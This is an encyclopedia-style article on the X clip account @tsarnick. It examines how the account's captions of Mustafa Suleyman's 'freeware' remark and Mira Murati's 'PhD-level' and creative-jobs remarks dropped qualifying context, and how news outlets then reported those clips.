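# Tsarathustra (@tsarnick), an X account that posts video clips of AI leaders

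## What the account is and how its posts are made

Tsarathustra (@tsarnick) is a pseudonymous clip account on X (formerly Twitter), meaning that it mainly posts clips of other people. Each clip is a short video extract from a longer recording, usually an interview, talk or hearing, in which a company executive, researcher or official talks about artificial intelligence. The clips are often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though speakers define it differently. A caption above each clip usually names the speaker and paraphrases the point.

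The account was active in June 2024, when it posted two clips that news articles later embedded. Digital Trends reproduced a post of 20 June in which Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, forecasts "PhD-level" models. Hollister (2024) embedded a post of 25 June showing Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in the Verge article *Microsoft's AI boss thinks it's perfectly okay to steal content*. It is unknown when the account began, how many followers it has, or whether it is still active in late 2026. Engagement figures are scarce. A saved copy of Hollister's article shows 434 likes and 377 replies under the Suleyman clip, but no view count.

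### From recording to post

Only the finished posts show how the account works, but most of the process can be inferred from their format. Each post requires choosing a recording, cutting an extract, writing a caption, and deciding whether to name the source, and information can be lost at every step.

Murati was speaking to Dartmouth Engineering. Suleyman was on stage with the CNBC presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin at the Aspen Ideas Festival, a conference in Colorado. The festival's podcast edition of their conversation, *AI Superthinker* (2024), runs to 47 minutes. Choosing one recording already leaves out what the speaker said on the same subject earlier or later, so a viewer cannot compare the remarks.

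The cut removes far more, as an example unrelated to @tsarnick shows. The software developer Simon Willison recorded a conversation with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, whose team cuts episodes into short vertical videos. Willison (2026) reported in April that one video from their conversation had drawn over 1.1 million views on Twitter. It lasted 48 seconds, or 0.8% of the full conversation, which ran for 1 hour 40 minutes.

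A short clip need not mislead anybody. Forty-eight seconds is long enough for a complete thought, and most of the omitted material has no bearing on the clip. Decontextualization occurs when a clip omits context that would change how people understand a statement, such as the question that prompted it, a condition, a date or an exception.

Whoever cuts a clip also decides which of the speaker's views people see. The Aspen Ideas Festival summarized the Suleyman conversation on its site as the views of a "level-headed advocate" who thinks that friction and regulation aren't necessarily bad for the industry. Kowatek's *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says he loves Sam Altman* covered Suleyman's admiration for OpenAI's chief executive and his complaint about "framing everything as a ferocious race", both from the same conversation. The @tsarnick post used his remarks on copyright. None of these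 accounts is false, but a reader who saw only one would have a poor idea of what the other two covered.

The account then adds a caption, the only part of the post that the speaker did not produce. Both June captions consist of the speaker's name, a colon, and a statement with few or no quotation marks. Playscripts and court transcripts use the same layout for a person's actual words, so a hurried reader can easily mistake the paraphrase for a quotation. Readers who play the video underneath can check the caption, but only against what the extract includes.

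It is unclear whether the account credits its sources. The Murati caption does not link to the source recording or name Dartmouth or the interviewer. The Suleyman caption, as shown in The Verge's embed, does not mention Aspen or Sorkin, but the embed cuts off at a "Show more" link, and the hidden text may include a credit. The account may also have posted links in replies, which an embed would not show. Readers who saw either post in a news article could not find the full recording through the visible caption and depended on the journalist to point them to it.

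Other clip accounts, such as @vitrupo, post in a similar format. On 24 June 2025, @vitrupo posted a clip of the New York University professor Ned Block discussing AI models' failure to depict analog clocks. Ludditus' blog post *The Great AI Leap Forward* embedded the clip and added a link to the full video.

### The "freeware" post

The Suleyman post of 25 June 2024 can be examined closely because several outlets published the surrounding conversation. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, and joined Microsoft in March 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman describes content on the open web* (2024) dates the interview to the Tuesday of that week, 25 June, so the clip was posted the same day.

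HotHardware's *Microsoft AI Chief Says It's OK To Scrape And Steal Content* gives a transcript of the exchange. Sorkin said first that much of the material used to train AI had come from the web, some of it from the open web and some not. He mentioned stories that OpenAI had turned YouTube videos into transcripts to train on. He then asked who should own the intellectual property (IP), who should get value from it and, "in very blunt terms", whether the AI companies had "effectively stolen the world's IP".

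Suleyman began his reply by calling this "a very fair argument". He then said that since the 1990s the "social contract" for content "already on the open web" has been "that it is fair use". He said that "anyone can copy it, recreate with it, reproduce with it" and that it had been "freeware, if you like".

Suleyman then described "a separate category", in which a website, publisher or news organization had explicitly told others not to scrape it (copy its pages automatically and in bulk) for any purpose except indexing, which lets people find its content. He called this case "a gray area" and expected it to "work its way through the courts".

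Sorkin asked Suleyman what he meant by a gray area. Suleyman answered that some people had taken that information and added, "I don't know who hasn't". He said the matter would go to litigation, and he thought "rightly so".

The @tsarnick caption gives Suleyman's title and name, then a colon, then a statement that under the "social contract", anything on the "open web" is "freeware" that companies may use "for training AI models". Comparing the caption with the exchange shows where each part came from.

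| Words or idea | Sorkin's question | Suleyman's answer | Caption, as embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open web" | yes | yes | yes |
| training AI | yes | no | yes |
| "stolen" | yes | no | no |
| "social contract" | no | yes | yes |
| "freeware" | no | yes, softened by "if you like" | yes, without the softener |
| "fair use" | no | yes | no |
| since the 1990s | no | yes | no |
| sites that refuse scraping | no | yes, "a gray area" | no |

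The caption's main addition is the phrase "for training AI models", which Suleyman did not say in this answer. He spoke of what "anyone" could do with web content. But Sorkin had asked him about training, and it is hard to see what else his answer could have been meant to justify, so the addition is a fair reading. The caption also changes the tense, from what the understanding "has been" to what the contract "is". This change is more or less fair too, although Suleyman's wording describes a custom that developed before anyone was training large models on the web.

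Dropping "fair use" matters more, because Microsoft and OpenAI were then having to argue about fair use in court. The New York Times had sued both companies in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital followed in April 2024. Fair use is a defense in US copyright law that lets a court excuse an unlicensed use after weighing what someone copied, why, how much, and whether the copying harms the owner. Freeware is software that anyone may download and use free of charge, normally because its owner allows it. Suleyman conflated the two, even though fair use concerns copying without permission, and the caption kept only the catchier term, "freeware".

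The largest omission is the separate category, which takes up 54 of the answer's roughly 115 words in HotHardware's transcript. A news publisher would need that part to tell whether Microsoft's AI chief had just called its archive free to use. It offers little reassurance, since Suleyman said only that courts would decide, not that AI companies should respect such refusals. But it does show that he considered the question unsettled for those sites, while he called the content of other sites free to use.

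The embed shows no running time, so it is unknown whether the video ended before this passage. At an ordinary speaking pace, the whole answer takes about 45 seconds, which would fit easily into a clip the length of Willison's. If the video did include the passage, only the caption left it out, and anyone who played the clip could have heard it.

Video also has an advantage over text here, because the written versions of the exchange disagree, while a viewer of the clip could hear what Suleyman said about the open web. kelaenderkoe's *Mustafa Suleyman's statements about copyright and AI* prints a transcript in which he says he doesn't know "who has and who hasn't" taken restricted content. That is neutral, whereas "I don't know who hasn't" comes close to saying that everybody did. The transcript also omits "freeware" from his answer, although it is introduced as including the segment with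 that word.

### How the press used it

Hollister's article appeared on Friday 28 June, three days after the post. It is a clear example of pickup, which is when a news outlet, newsletter or forum uses a clip. Hollister quoted the end of Sorkin's question, embedded the @tsarnick post where Suleyman's reply would come, and printed the "freeware" passage below it. The printed quotation starts after "a very fair argument", so the text alone did not show that Suleyman had opened with a concession, or at least a polite remark.

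Hollister then linked a YouTube recording and argued that copyright protects a work from the moment of its creation, that publishing on the web does not waive it, and that courts, not a social contract, decide what is fair use. Further down, he gave more of Suleyman's position than the caption had, quoting in full the remarks about a separate category and connecting them with robots.txt, the text file a website uses to tell bots to stay away.

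Sorkin used the word "stolen", and Suleyman never adopted it. The Verge nevertheless wrote in its headline that he thought it was "perfectly okay to steal content", and HotHardware's headline was similar. Both outlets were characterizing his view, as headlines often do. Despite its omissions, the @tsarnick caption was more restrained because it quoted a word he had actually used.

Other outlets also misreported his opening words. The Daily Telegraph (2024) gave his reply to the question about theft as "No", and SiliconANGLE wrote that he "replied in the negative". That is a defensible summary of the conclusion he reached about open-web content, but it is not what he said.

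More outlets kept Suleyman's separate category for sites that opt out than the caption might suggest, though some altered it in different ways. SiliconANGLE quoted it, as did Goodwin in *Microsoft AI CEO*, an article for the trade site Search Engine Land that also pointed readers to CNBC's full video. But Goodwin introduced these sites as "the only exception" to Suleyman's rule, which is firmer than "a gray area". heise online's *Head of Microsoft AI considers content on the internet to be "freeware"* called the category his one caveat and directed readers to the remarks from minute 14:30 of the NBC video. The South African technology site htxt quoted both halves but then reported Suleyman as saying that training on protected content "wasn't right", whereas in HotHardware's transcript he called the litigation right.

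It is harder to tell how much of this coverage the @tsarnick post caused. According to htxt, the interview "flew under the radar" until a clip began to trend at the weekend. That is broadly plausible, given the three quiet days between the post and The Verge's article, but Hollister and SiliconANGLE both published on the Friday, before the weekend began. SiliconANGLE also credited the technology site Windows Central with reporting the discussion that same day. Kowatek's article on the Altman remark, which dates the interview only to "Tuesday", suggests that reporters had noticed the conversation within days and had picked a different line from it. htxt did not name the account whose clip was trending, so the clip may have been somebody else's. The firm link between @tsarnick and the coverage is the embed in The Verge.

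## The forecasts and warnings it circulated

The best documented forecast among the account's posts is Murati's. She made it on 8 June 2024, twelve days before the clip appeared, at Dartmouth's engineering school, where she had studied. Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, reported for the school that about 200 people attended. Jeffrey Blackburn, a Dartmouth trustee and former Amazon executive, moderated.

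Murati said that OpenAI systems like GPT-3 had "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and that systems like GPT-4 were closer to a smart high-school student. She expected PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" "in the next couple of years". Larsen (2024), in *GPT-5 will have ‘Ph.D.-level’ intelligence*, the Digital Trends article that embedded the clip, reported that when the interviewer asked whether this would happen in the next year, Murati nodded, then changed the estimate to a year and a half. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* quotes her answer as "A year and a half, let's say."

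### From "specific tasks" to GPT-5

The @tsarnick caption keeps the comparisons to a toddler and a high-schooler, followed by the forecast that "PhD-level" models will arrive with "the next gen", due for release "in a year and a half".

The caption's biggest change was to turn Murati's rough date for a level of ability into a date for a product release. A company can reach a level of ability in the laboratory months before it sells anything, or release a new generation that falls short of its hopes. Still, the inference was natural, because she had just named two GPT models in order and most listeners would expect a third.

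The caption also omits "for specific tasks", which was central to Murati's meaning. Larsen quotes her as saying that existing systems were "already human-level in specific tasks" and that "in a lot of tasks, they're not". She was forecasting a machine that would be very good at some things, which falls well short of OpenAI's definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Saunders (2024), a former member of the company's technical staff, quoted that definition to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. Without the omitted words, a reader could take "PhD-level" to mean PhD-level at everything, which sounds a lot like AGI.

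The account also dropped some small qualifying words. It left "maybe" out of the toddler comparison, and omitting "let's say" made a rough guess look like a firm timeline.

Larsen supplied the name GPT-5. Murati does not use it in any of the remarks that Larsen, Golec or The Decoder quoted, though she may have used it elsewhere in the conversation. Larsen described the conversation as an interview "that was posted on X", so he probably worked from the clip. He also quoted "for specific tasks", so the video probably included those words, which the caption left out. In his headline, he nevertheless attributed PhD-level intelligence to GPT-5 without that limit, which appeared only in the body of the article. He acknowledged some uncertainty, calling the model "GPT-5, or whatever it will be called" and writing that "if that's true" it might not arrive until late 2025 or early 2026.

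He also wrote that Murati had spoken "yesterday", which matches the date of the post, not the date of the talk. Golec had reported the talk on Dartmouth's site on 10 June. Golec's first paragraph included the PhD comparison, with the qualifiers "may" and "for specific tasks", but didn't mention the timeframe of a year and a half.

Dataconomy embedded the same post and also described a progression "from GPT-4 to GPT-5". Its sentence comparing this to the path from high school to university closely resembles Larsen's. One article may well have drawn on the other, so the two don't count as independent readings of what Murati meant.

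Other coverage shows that Murati's limit to specific tasks could be lost without the caption, and that it was unclear which model she meant. The Tom's Guide headline, *OpenAI CTO says ChatGPT will have 'Phd level intelligence'*, attached the forecast to ChatGPT and left out the limit. According to a note at the top of The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5*, a long newsletter article, Murati said that the next GPT model "would be ready in a year and a half", and some people took this to be GPT-6. The Decoder, which illustrated its article with a frame from Dartmouth's YouTube video, included both the limit and the date in its headline.

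| Version | What would reach PhD level | When |
|---|---|---|
| Murati at Dartmouth | AI systems, "for specific tasks" | "the next couple of years", then "a year and a half, let's say" |
| @tsarnick caption | "the next gen" | on release, "in a year and a half" |
| Larsen | GPT-5; limit missing from the headline | possibly late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Tom's Guide headline | ChatGPT | "in the next 2 years" |
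| The Decoder headline | AI, "in certain fields" | 18 months |

### How the forecast turned out

A year and a half after the talk was early December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *GPT-5*, a page on LifeArchitect.ai that tracks the model's history. If "the next gen" meant GPT-5, it came out about four months before the caption's date, and Larsen's tentative estimate was too late.

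Whether it was PhD-level is harder to settle, because the phrase had no fixed meaning when Murati used it. A forecast stated in terms of school and university degrees is easy to picture, but nobody can say exactly what result would prove it wrong. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, told the Senate three months after the clip that there were no agreed, scientifically grounded methods for comparing the "intelligence" levels of AI models. She added in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect.

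Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that using GPT-5 was "like talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". That goes well beyond what Murati had forecast and is closer to the caption. The company's test results were more modest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model, when using reasoning, matched or outperformed experts in roughly half the cases, on tasks from more than 40 occupations. That looks much more like "specific tasks" than "any topic", and since the occupations include sales and logistics, the comparison isn't really with people who hold doctorates.

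Altman's remark prompted the computer scientist Lance Fortnow to write *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?*, a post of 17 September 2025 on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow suggested defining it as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programs test this with an oral exam, in which a candidate answers questions about papers from a list. Larsen and The Decoder both mention another 2024 forecast that fits this definition. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, expected the next generation of models to pass PhD exams. Larsen thought Murati's remark confirmed such claims, but Scott was not an independent source, because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and investor.

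Fortnow then tried the exam by questioning GPT-5 about two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper showed that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't, so a good answer had to explain how both could be right. Fortnow found the replies more technical than he would have liked, but thought the model would probably have passed.

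This was one professor's trial with two papers, and his readers found weak points in it. One noted that the newer paper cites the older one, which makes the apparent contradiction easier to handle. Another objected that an oral exam works on people because they can't remember a great deal without understanding it. A machine might be able to, and then passing would be weaker evidence that it understands. A third thought GPT-5 was as insightful as any good PhD student in a 30-minute conversation but couldn't stay with one problem for the months a research paper takes.

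Fortnow considered original research a higher standard that language models "for the most part" had not met. They have since met it. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...".

Murati's original forecast came true even by the stricter standard, since May 2026 is just inside the "couple of years" she first gave, mathematical research is a specific task, and she had not promised a product. It also came true by her shorter deadline if passing something like Fortnow's exam is enough. The caption's version was less accurate. A new generation came out in time, but calling it PhD-level without qualification requires accepting Altman's description over his company's own figures.

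### Safety and the question of slant

Of the two documented posts from June 2024, Murati's was a forecast about capability and Suleyman's concerned copyright. Neither was a warning. Murati also spoke about safety at Dartmouth, but the caption on her post doesn't mention it.

She thought more capable AI would be safer. Golec quotes her as saying "It's much easier to direct a smarter system", because one can tell it not to do certain things. She said capability and safety were "not separate domains". She also wanted advanced systems regulated where the risk of harm is high, and according to The Decoder, she said developers have to build safeguards alongside the technology. The Decoder's writer observed that she seemed to be thinking more of problems like misinformation than of a superintelligent AI wiping out humanity.

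Toner's testimony contradicts the optimistic part of this. She described current safety methods, such as training chatbots to avoid saying certain things, as "bandaids" that probably won't hold as the underlying systems get smarter. The two arguments are partly about different failures. Murati is surely right that a smarter system understands an instruction better, but Toner worries about whether it will follow the instruction, and a system can understand a rule and still break it. Someone who saw only the caption learned that much smarter models were coming soon, but not why Murati was calm about them or why her reasoning might be wrong.

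That omission makes the post less reassuring than the talk, but not alarming. The account could also have chosen a broader forecast. When Blackburn asked which industries AI would affect most, Murati answered "Everything", and said that no area of cognitive work would be unaffected. That remark is arguably more unsettling, but the account may well have chosen the PhD forecast because it has a date and a memorable comparison.

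It is unclear whether @tsarnick posted clips from the hearing of 17 September 2024, at which Toner and Saunders testified, or interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner whom Toner quoted on the odds of disaster. Such warnings did circulate on X, and the links in Toner's footnote include a post by another account, @liron, apparently as the source for Hinton's words. Hinton said, "I think we've got a better than even chance of surviving", and then that the chance of a superintelligence taking over was "much more" than 1%. A caption that quoted only one of these statements could make him sound either hopeful or grim. Partial quotation could distort Saunders's spoken testimony in the same way. *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Haggstrom, 2024) quotes him as seeing "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three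 years, but then saying that it would probably take longer.

Even without such editing, viewers could interpret Murati's clip in opposite ways. Larsen expected some readers to be disappointed that the next big step was "that far away", even though PhD-level intelligence within eighteen months sounds like a bold promise. Someone who shared Toner's worries could have found the same date alarmingly close.

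On this evidence, the account did not lean towards either alarm or optimism. Both of its documented captions are firmer than what the speaker said. The Murati caption left out "let's say" and "for specific tasks", and the Suleyman caption left out "if you like" and his mention of a gray area. Journalists' choices may partly explain this pattern. Both posts come from a single week and are on record because journalists embedded them in articles, not because anyone sampled the account's output. A journalist looking for a story has more use for a flat statement than a careful one, so any captions that were more cautious would have been less likely to appear in an article.

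## How the clips became news and what context was lost

By 21 June 2024 the account had posted another clip from Murati's Dartmouth talk, and this one made people angry. Asked whether OpenAI's tools could write scripts and make films, Murati said that they could do so "as a tool", that people would collaborate with it, and that it would "make our creativity expand", according to NBC Connecticut, which carried a CNBC report. She added that some creative jobs might disappear, "but maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". Much of the coverage left out the condition that followed in the same sentence, "if the content that comes out of it is not very high quality".

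### Forms of pickup

How easily readers could find the missing words depended on how an outlet used the clip. Know Your Meme's *OpenAI's Mira Murati Says AI May Kill Some Jobs* (2024) embedded the post and named @tsarnick in the text. An embed lets readers play the video, compare it with the caption and see who posted it without leaving the article. But it doesn't show what came before or after the clip, and the video disappears if the account deletes the post.

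Other writers mention a video on X without saying who posted it. Larsen's text did this, but the post embedded below it showed the account's name. When an article has no embed, like htxt's on the Suleyman interview, readers learn that a clip is spreading but have to search for it, and may find a different cut of the same conversation.

Some outlets pointed readers to the source recording. No Film School's *OpenAI’s CTO Says “Some Creative Jobs Maybe Will Go Away”* credited @tsarnick with a "very clear pull quote" and printed it without the condition. It then linked Dartmouth's YouTube video under the heading "The Full Quote for Context", but never wrote the full quote out. Global Nerdy's *OpenAI CTO says “maybe some creative jobs shouldn’t exist”* also left the condition out, but embedded the whole talk and placed the remark at around 29:30, where readers could hear the rest of the sentence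 within seconds. Coverage that points to the source like this is the most useful kind, because readers can check the question and the qualifications as well as the words.

Forums and newsletters often pass on only a line of text. A comment in the LessWrong thread *Zachary's Shortform* stated that Murati had said "next gen models" would come out in 18 months. That is very close to the @tsarnick caption on her PhD-level forecast, though the comment doesn't credit the account. The commenter took her words as support for a confidential source who had apparently said that GPT-5 would be late. A reply suggested that the source might have got the idea from the Dartmouth talk, in which case the two were one piece of evidence. The reply also corrected the wording by pointing to the video at around 13:30, quoting "for specific tasks", and noting that Murati "doesn't say GPT-5 specifically but does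 sort of imply that".

### Where the condition went

It is not known whether the account's clip and caption included the condition about quality. Know Your Meme and No Film School both credit the post and end the quotation at "in the first place", which suggests the caption ended there too, if it quoted the remark at all.

The video may have run longer. The Lemmy thread *OpenAI's Mira Murati* has the shortened quotation as its title. A commenter, maegul, objected that "the line after the quote" refers to low-quality output, and later mentioned having watched a clip but not the whole interview. So at least one clip in circulation probably included the condition, though maegul didn't say who had posted it.

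Whatever the account's role, several journalists had enough material to restore the condition at the end of Murati's disputed sentence and didn't. *AI could kill creative jobs* (Lake, 2024), in Fortune, quoted her later remarks that some jobs would be lost and some gained, and that "strictly repetitive" ones were most at risk, but cut the disputed sentence short in both the headline and the text. *Some creative jobs may go away* (Dixit, 2024), in Business Today, quoted long passages with the "um"s left in, including one about learning topology, but omitted the thirteen words that completed the sentence.

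PetaPixel's *OpenAI CTO* (2024) went further and altered the quotation. Its headline quotes Murati as saying "Some Creative Jobs Will Go Away", but she had said "maybe will". The clip can't have caused the omission, because PetaPixel's first sentence includes the "maybe".

The oddest omission is in Velasco's HotHardware article, *OpenAI CTO Says AI Could Kill Creative Jobs*. Velasco wrote that Murati should have explained which jobs she meant and that "more context would have gone a long way", but left out the condition, which was Murati's attempt, however thin, to explain that.

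Other writers kept the condition. The technology newsletter Disconnect printed the whole sentence, as did Windows Central's *As the AI 'grim reaper' haunts more creative jobs*, which also put the condition in its headline, though with "existed" in place of "been there". It credited Fortune, whose article lacks those words, but may have taken them from a YouTube video it embedded. PYMNTS's *AI Leading to New Tools, Job Cuts in Creative Industries* included the condition in a summary of CNBC's report.

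The short version was still in use in June 2026, when TechRadar made the remark its "quote of the day" in *Some creative jobs maybe will go away*. The headline ends the quote at "in the first place", but the article includes the full sentence and cites CNBC.

| Outlet | Condition in headline | Condition in text | Other parts of the talk quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know Your Meme | no | no | no |
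| No Film School | no | no | no, but links the full video |
| Dixit | no | no | yes |
| Lake | no | no | yes |
| PetaPixel | no | no | yes |
| Velasco | no | no | no |
| PYMNTS | no | yes | yes, through CNBC |
| Windows Central | yes | yes | yes |
| TechRadar | no | yes | yes, through CNBC |

These articles are not a random sample, so the proportions mean little. But three of the writers who omitted the condition quoted other parts of the talk, so lack of access to the source doesn't explain the omission. They may have seen the short version first on X and gone to the recording only for extra material.

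### How much the condition changes

The short version implies that if AI can take over a creative job, perhaps nobody should have had that job. The full sentence gives a different reason, that the work was poor. Omitting that reason loses important context, because the short version includes illustrators who do good work and the full sentence doesn't obviously include them.

Yet people who knew the full sentence disliked it too. *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong* (Elliott, 2024), a student's guest column in The Dartmouth, opened with the short version and gave the rest later. Elliott argued that the condition didn't help, because Murati was "conflating job performance with the jobs themselves". The objection is sound, since a magazine with bad illustrations may just need a better illustrator, and the bad work doesn't show that the job should never have existed.

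Disconnect asked who would judge what is "not very high quality", and said many people would describe AI-generated images the same way. It said technology executives would probably not see the use of critical or less commercial art. The condition does little to reassure artists who expect their work to be judged low quality.

The top comment on Lemmy, with 90 votes, was a joke that if jobs without high-quality output had to go, AI should start by replacing chief executives. The joke depends on that condition, so its author evidently knew of it even though the thread's title had left it out. Another commenter, maegul, read Murati's remark more charitably, as being about routine corporate work that nobody would miss. octopus_ink replied that no job is worthless to the person whose bills it pays and that the context didn't make the remark much better.

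Some accounts also omitted the preceding question. Dixit wrote that Murati was responding to a question about job losses. CNBC reported that the question was about scripts and films, and that her remark about jobs followed a prediction that creativity would expand. She had raised lost jobs herself, in a mostly optimistic answer. That makes her sound less like an executive defending layoffs, and perhaps more careless.

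### The anger and the clarification

Know Your Meme compared Murati to Lord Farquaad, the villain of the film *Shrek*, who tells his knights that some of them may die but that it is a sacrifice he is willing to make. It quoted a reply to the @tsarnick post accusing her of "saying the quiet part out loud", and reported that some technically minded users agreed with her. PetaPixel quoted Giovanni Colantonio, who called the remark a "despicable soundbite" and argued on X that generative AI "kneecaps creativity". On 1 July the web comic Penny Arcade (2024) published a strip based on the remark, which the comic's writer described as "doing numbers these days".

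A common complaint was that OpenAI had trained its models on the work of the people Murati seemed to be dismissing. She had discussed this at Dartmouth. Golec reported her saying that OpenAI was experimenting with ways to compensate people whose work its systems use. MudMan, a Lemmy commenter who had watched the whole talk, thought her ideas on this were "clearly not a priority and not a full solution". Readers who saw only the short quotation could not tell from it that she had discussed the subject at all.

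Murati replied on X a few days after Dartmouth published the video. 80 Level's *AI is Going to Kill "Some Creative Jobs", According to OpenAI's CTO* quotes part of her reply. She compared AI to spreadsheets, which changed the work of accountants and bookkeepers, and said AI tools could write online ads or make "generic images and templates". She distinguished "temporary creative tasks" from "the kind that add lasting meaning and value to society", and said handing the repetitive parts to AI would free people for higher-level choices.

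On X she restored the missing condition, but she also changed the claim. At Dartmouth she had talked about jobs and the quality of what they produce, while on X she talked about tasks and whether their results last. The move from jobs to tasks softens the claim considerably, because someone can hand over a task and keep the job. But lasting is a harsher test than quality, since an excellent advertisement can be forgotten in a month, and many illustrators and copywriters make their living from such work.

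80 Level, a publication for game and digital artists, called the statement "an apparent attempt at damage control" and said it only increased the anger. It also reported that viewers had disliked the original video "to oblivion" and left thousands of angry comments, but gave no count. Its tone is openly hostile, so these claims are better read as impressions than as measurements.

### The wrong date

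Dartmouth Engineering's official event listing, *AI Everywhere*, dates the talk to 8 June. But on 21 June Know Your Meme wrote that Murati had spoken "two days ago", which would be 19 June. CNBC also gave 19 June, and PYMNTS repeated that date. Dixit wrote on 22 June that the conversation had taken place "this week", and Disconnect wrote "earlier this week". Lake and Fox Business' *OpenAI CTO says AI may fill some creative industry jobs* both said "earlier this month", which is true of either date.

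Most likely, Dartmouth uploaded the full video on or about 19 June, and journalists mistook the upload date, which YouTube displays, for the date of the talk. The exact upload date is unconfirmed, but No Film School described the video as a few days old while the quotation was still "making its rounds".

The @tsarnick clips explain the error less well. The PhD clip went up on 20 June, which fits Larsen's "yesterday" but not the 19th. The posting date of the creative-jobs clip is unclear, so that post could have misled Know Your Meme. Dixit had plainly worked from much more of the talk and still placed it in the wrong week, so the post can't easily account for that mistake. The source recording can restore a condition missing from a clip, but it may not show when the talk was recorded.

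The mistake affected the argument in one article. Velasco thought Murati had explained herself much better at the Cannes Lions advertising festival "during the same week", but the festival ran from 17 to 21 June that year, so the two appearances were at least nine days apart.

The wrong date also hides how the story began. The Dartmouth audience heard the remark on 8 June. Golec's report for the engineering school, published two days later, doesn't mention it, but reports Murati saying that AI would let people shed repetitive tasks and expand their creative work. Dixit wrote that the remark had caused debate "among those in attendance and online", and Elliott recalled that it "turned some heads". But the press didn't cover it until nearly two weeks after the talk, when the video was online and people had begun sharing the quotation.

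### The case against clips, and the reply

The delay is a good argument for clip accounts. Murati, an executive at one of the most important AI companies, had told an audience that some creative jobs perhaps should never have existed, and the host institution's article left the remark out. Few people would have sat through half an hour of a campus talk to find it. The clip also let people hear Murati say it herself rather than read a journalist's paraphrase.

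Critics of the practice reply that the clips that spread are the ones that provoke people most, and that hardly anyone looks for the rest. maegul thought it "obvious that rage baiting was going on". MudMan objected to "deliberately out of context quotes" and recommended the full interview. Murati said in that interview that nobody had rigorously studied how many jobs AI would create or destroy, and that someone should do so.

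Research on news links supports the worry that people don't look further. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links, and found that about three quarters of the shares came from users who had not clicked on the link first. People who share an article that way rely on its headline, and most headlines about Murati's remark left out her condition.

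The finding applies less directly to clips, because the study covered links on Facebook, while a video on X plays in the feed and people can hear the speaker without opening anything. A clip that includes the whole sentence may therefore inform its audience better than an article with a shortened headline. This advantage is lost if the clip stops early, because seeing and hearing the speaker seems to prove to viewers that they have heard the whole statement.

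Clips are also an unreliable way to find what matters in a long recording. MudMan thought the most chilling part of the Dartmouth talk was the passage where Murati said OpenAI might eventually let people customize their chatbots' moral and political views on top of a common standard, and gave churches as an example. None of the articles on the creative-jobs remark discussed it. It takes longer to explain than an insult to artists, and may not make a good clip.

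The people who complained about quotation out of context did not criticize @tsarnick. The Lemmy thread doesn't mention the account, and Know Your Meme and No Film School treated it as an ordinary source. The coverage of this clip contains anger at Murati and OpenAI but no criticism of the account by name, though such criticism may exist elsewhere.
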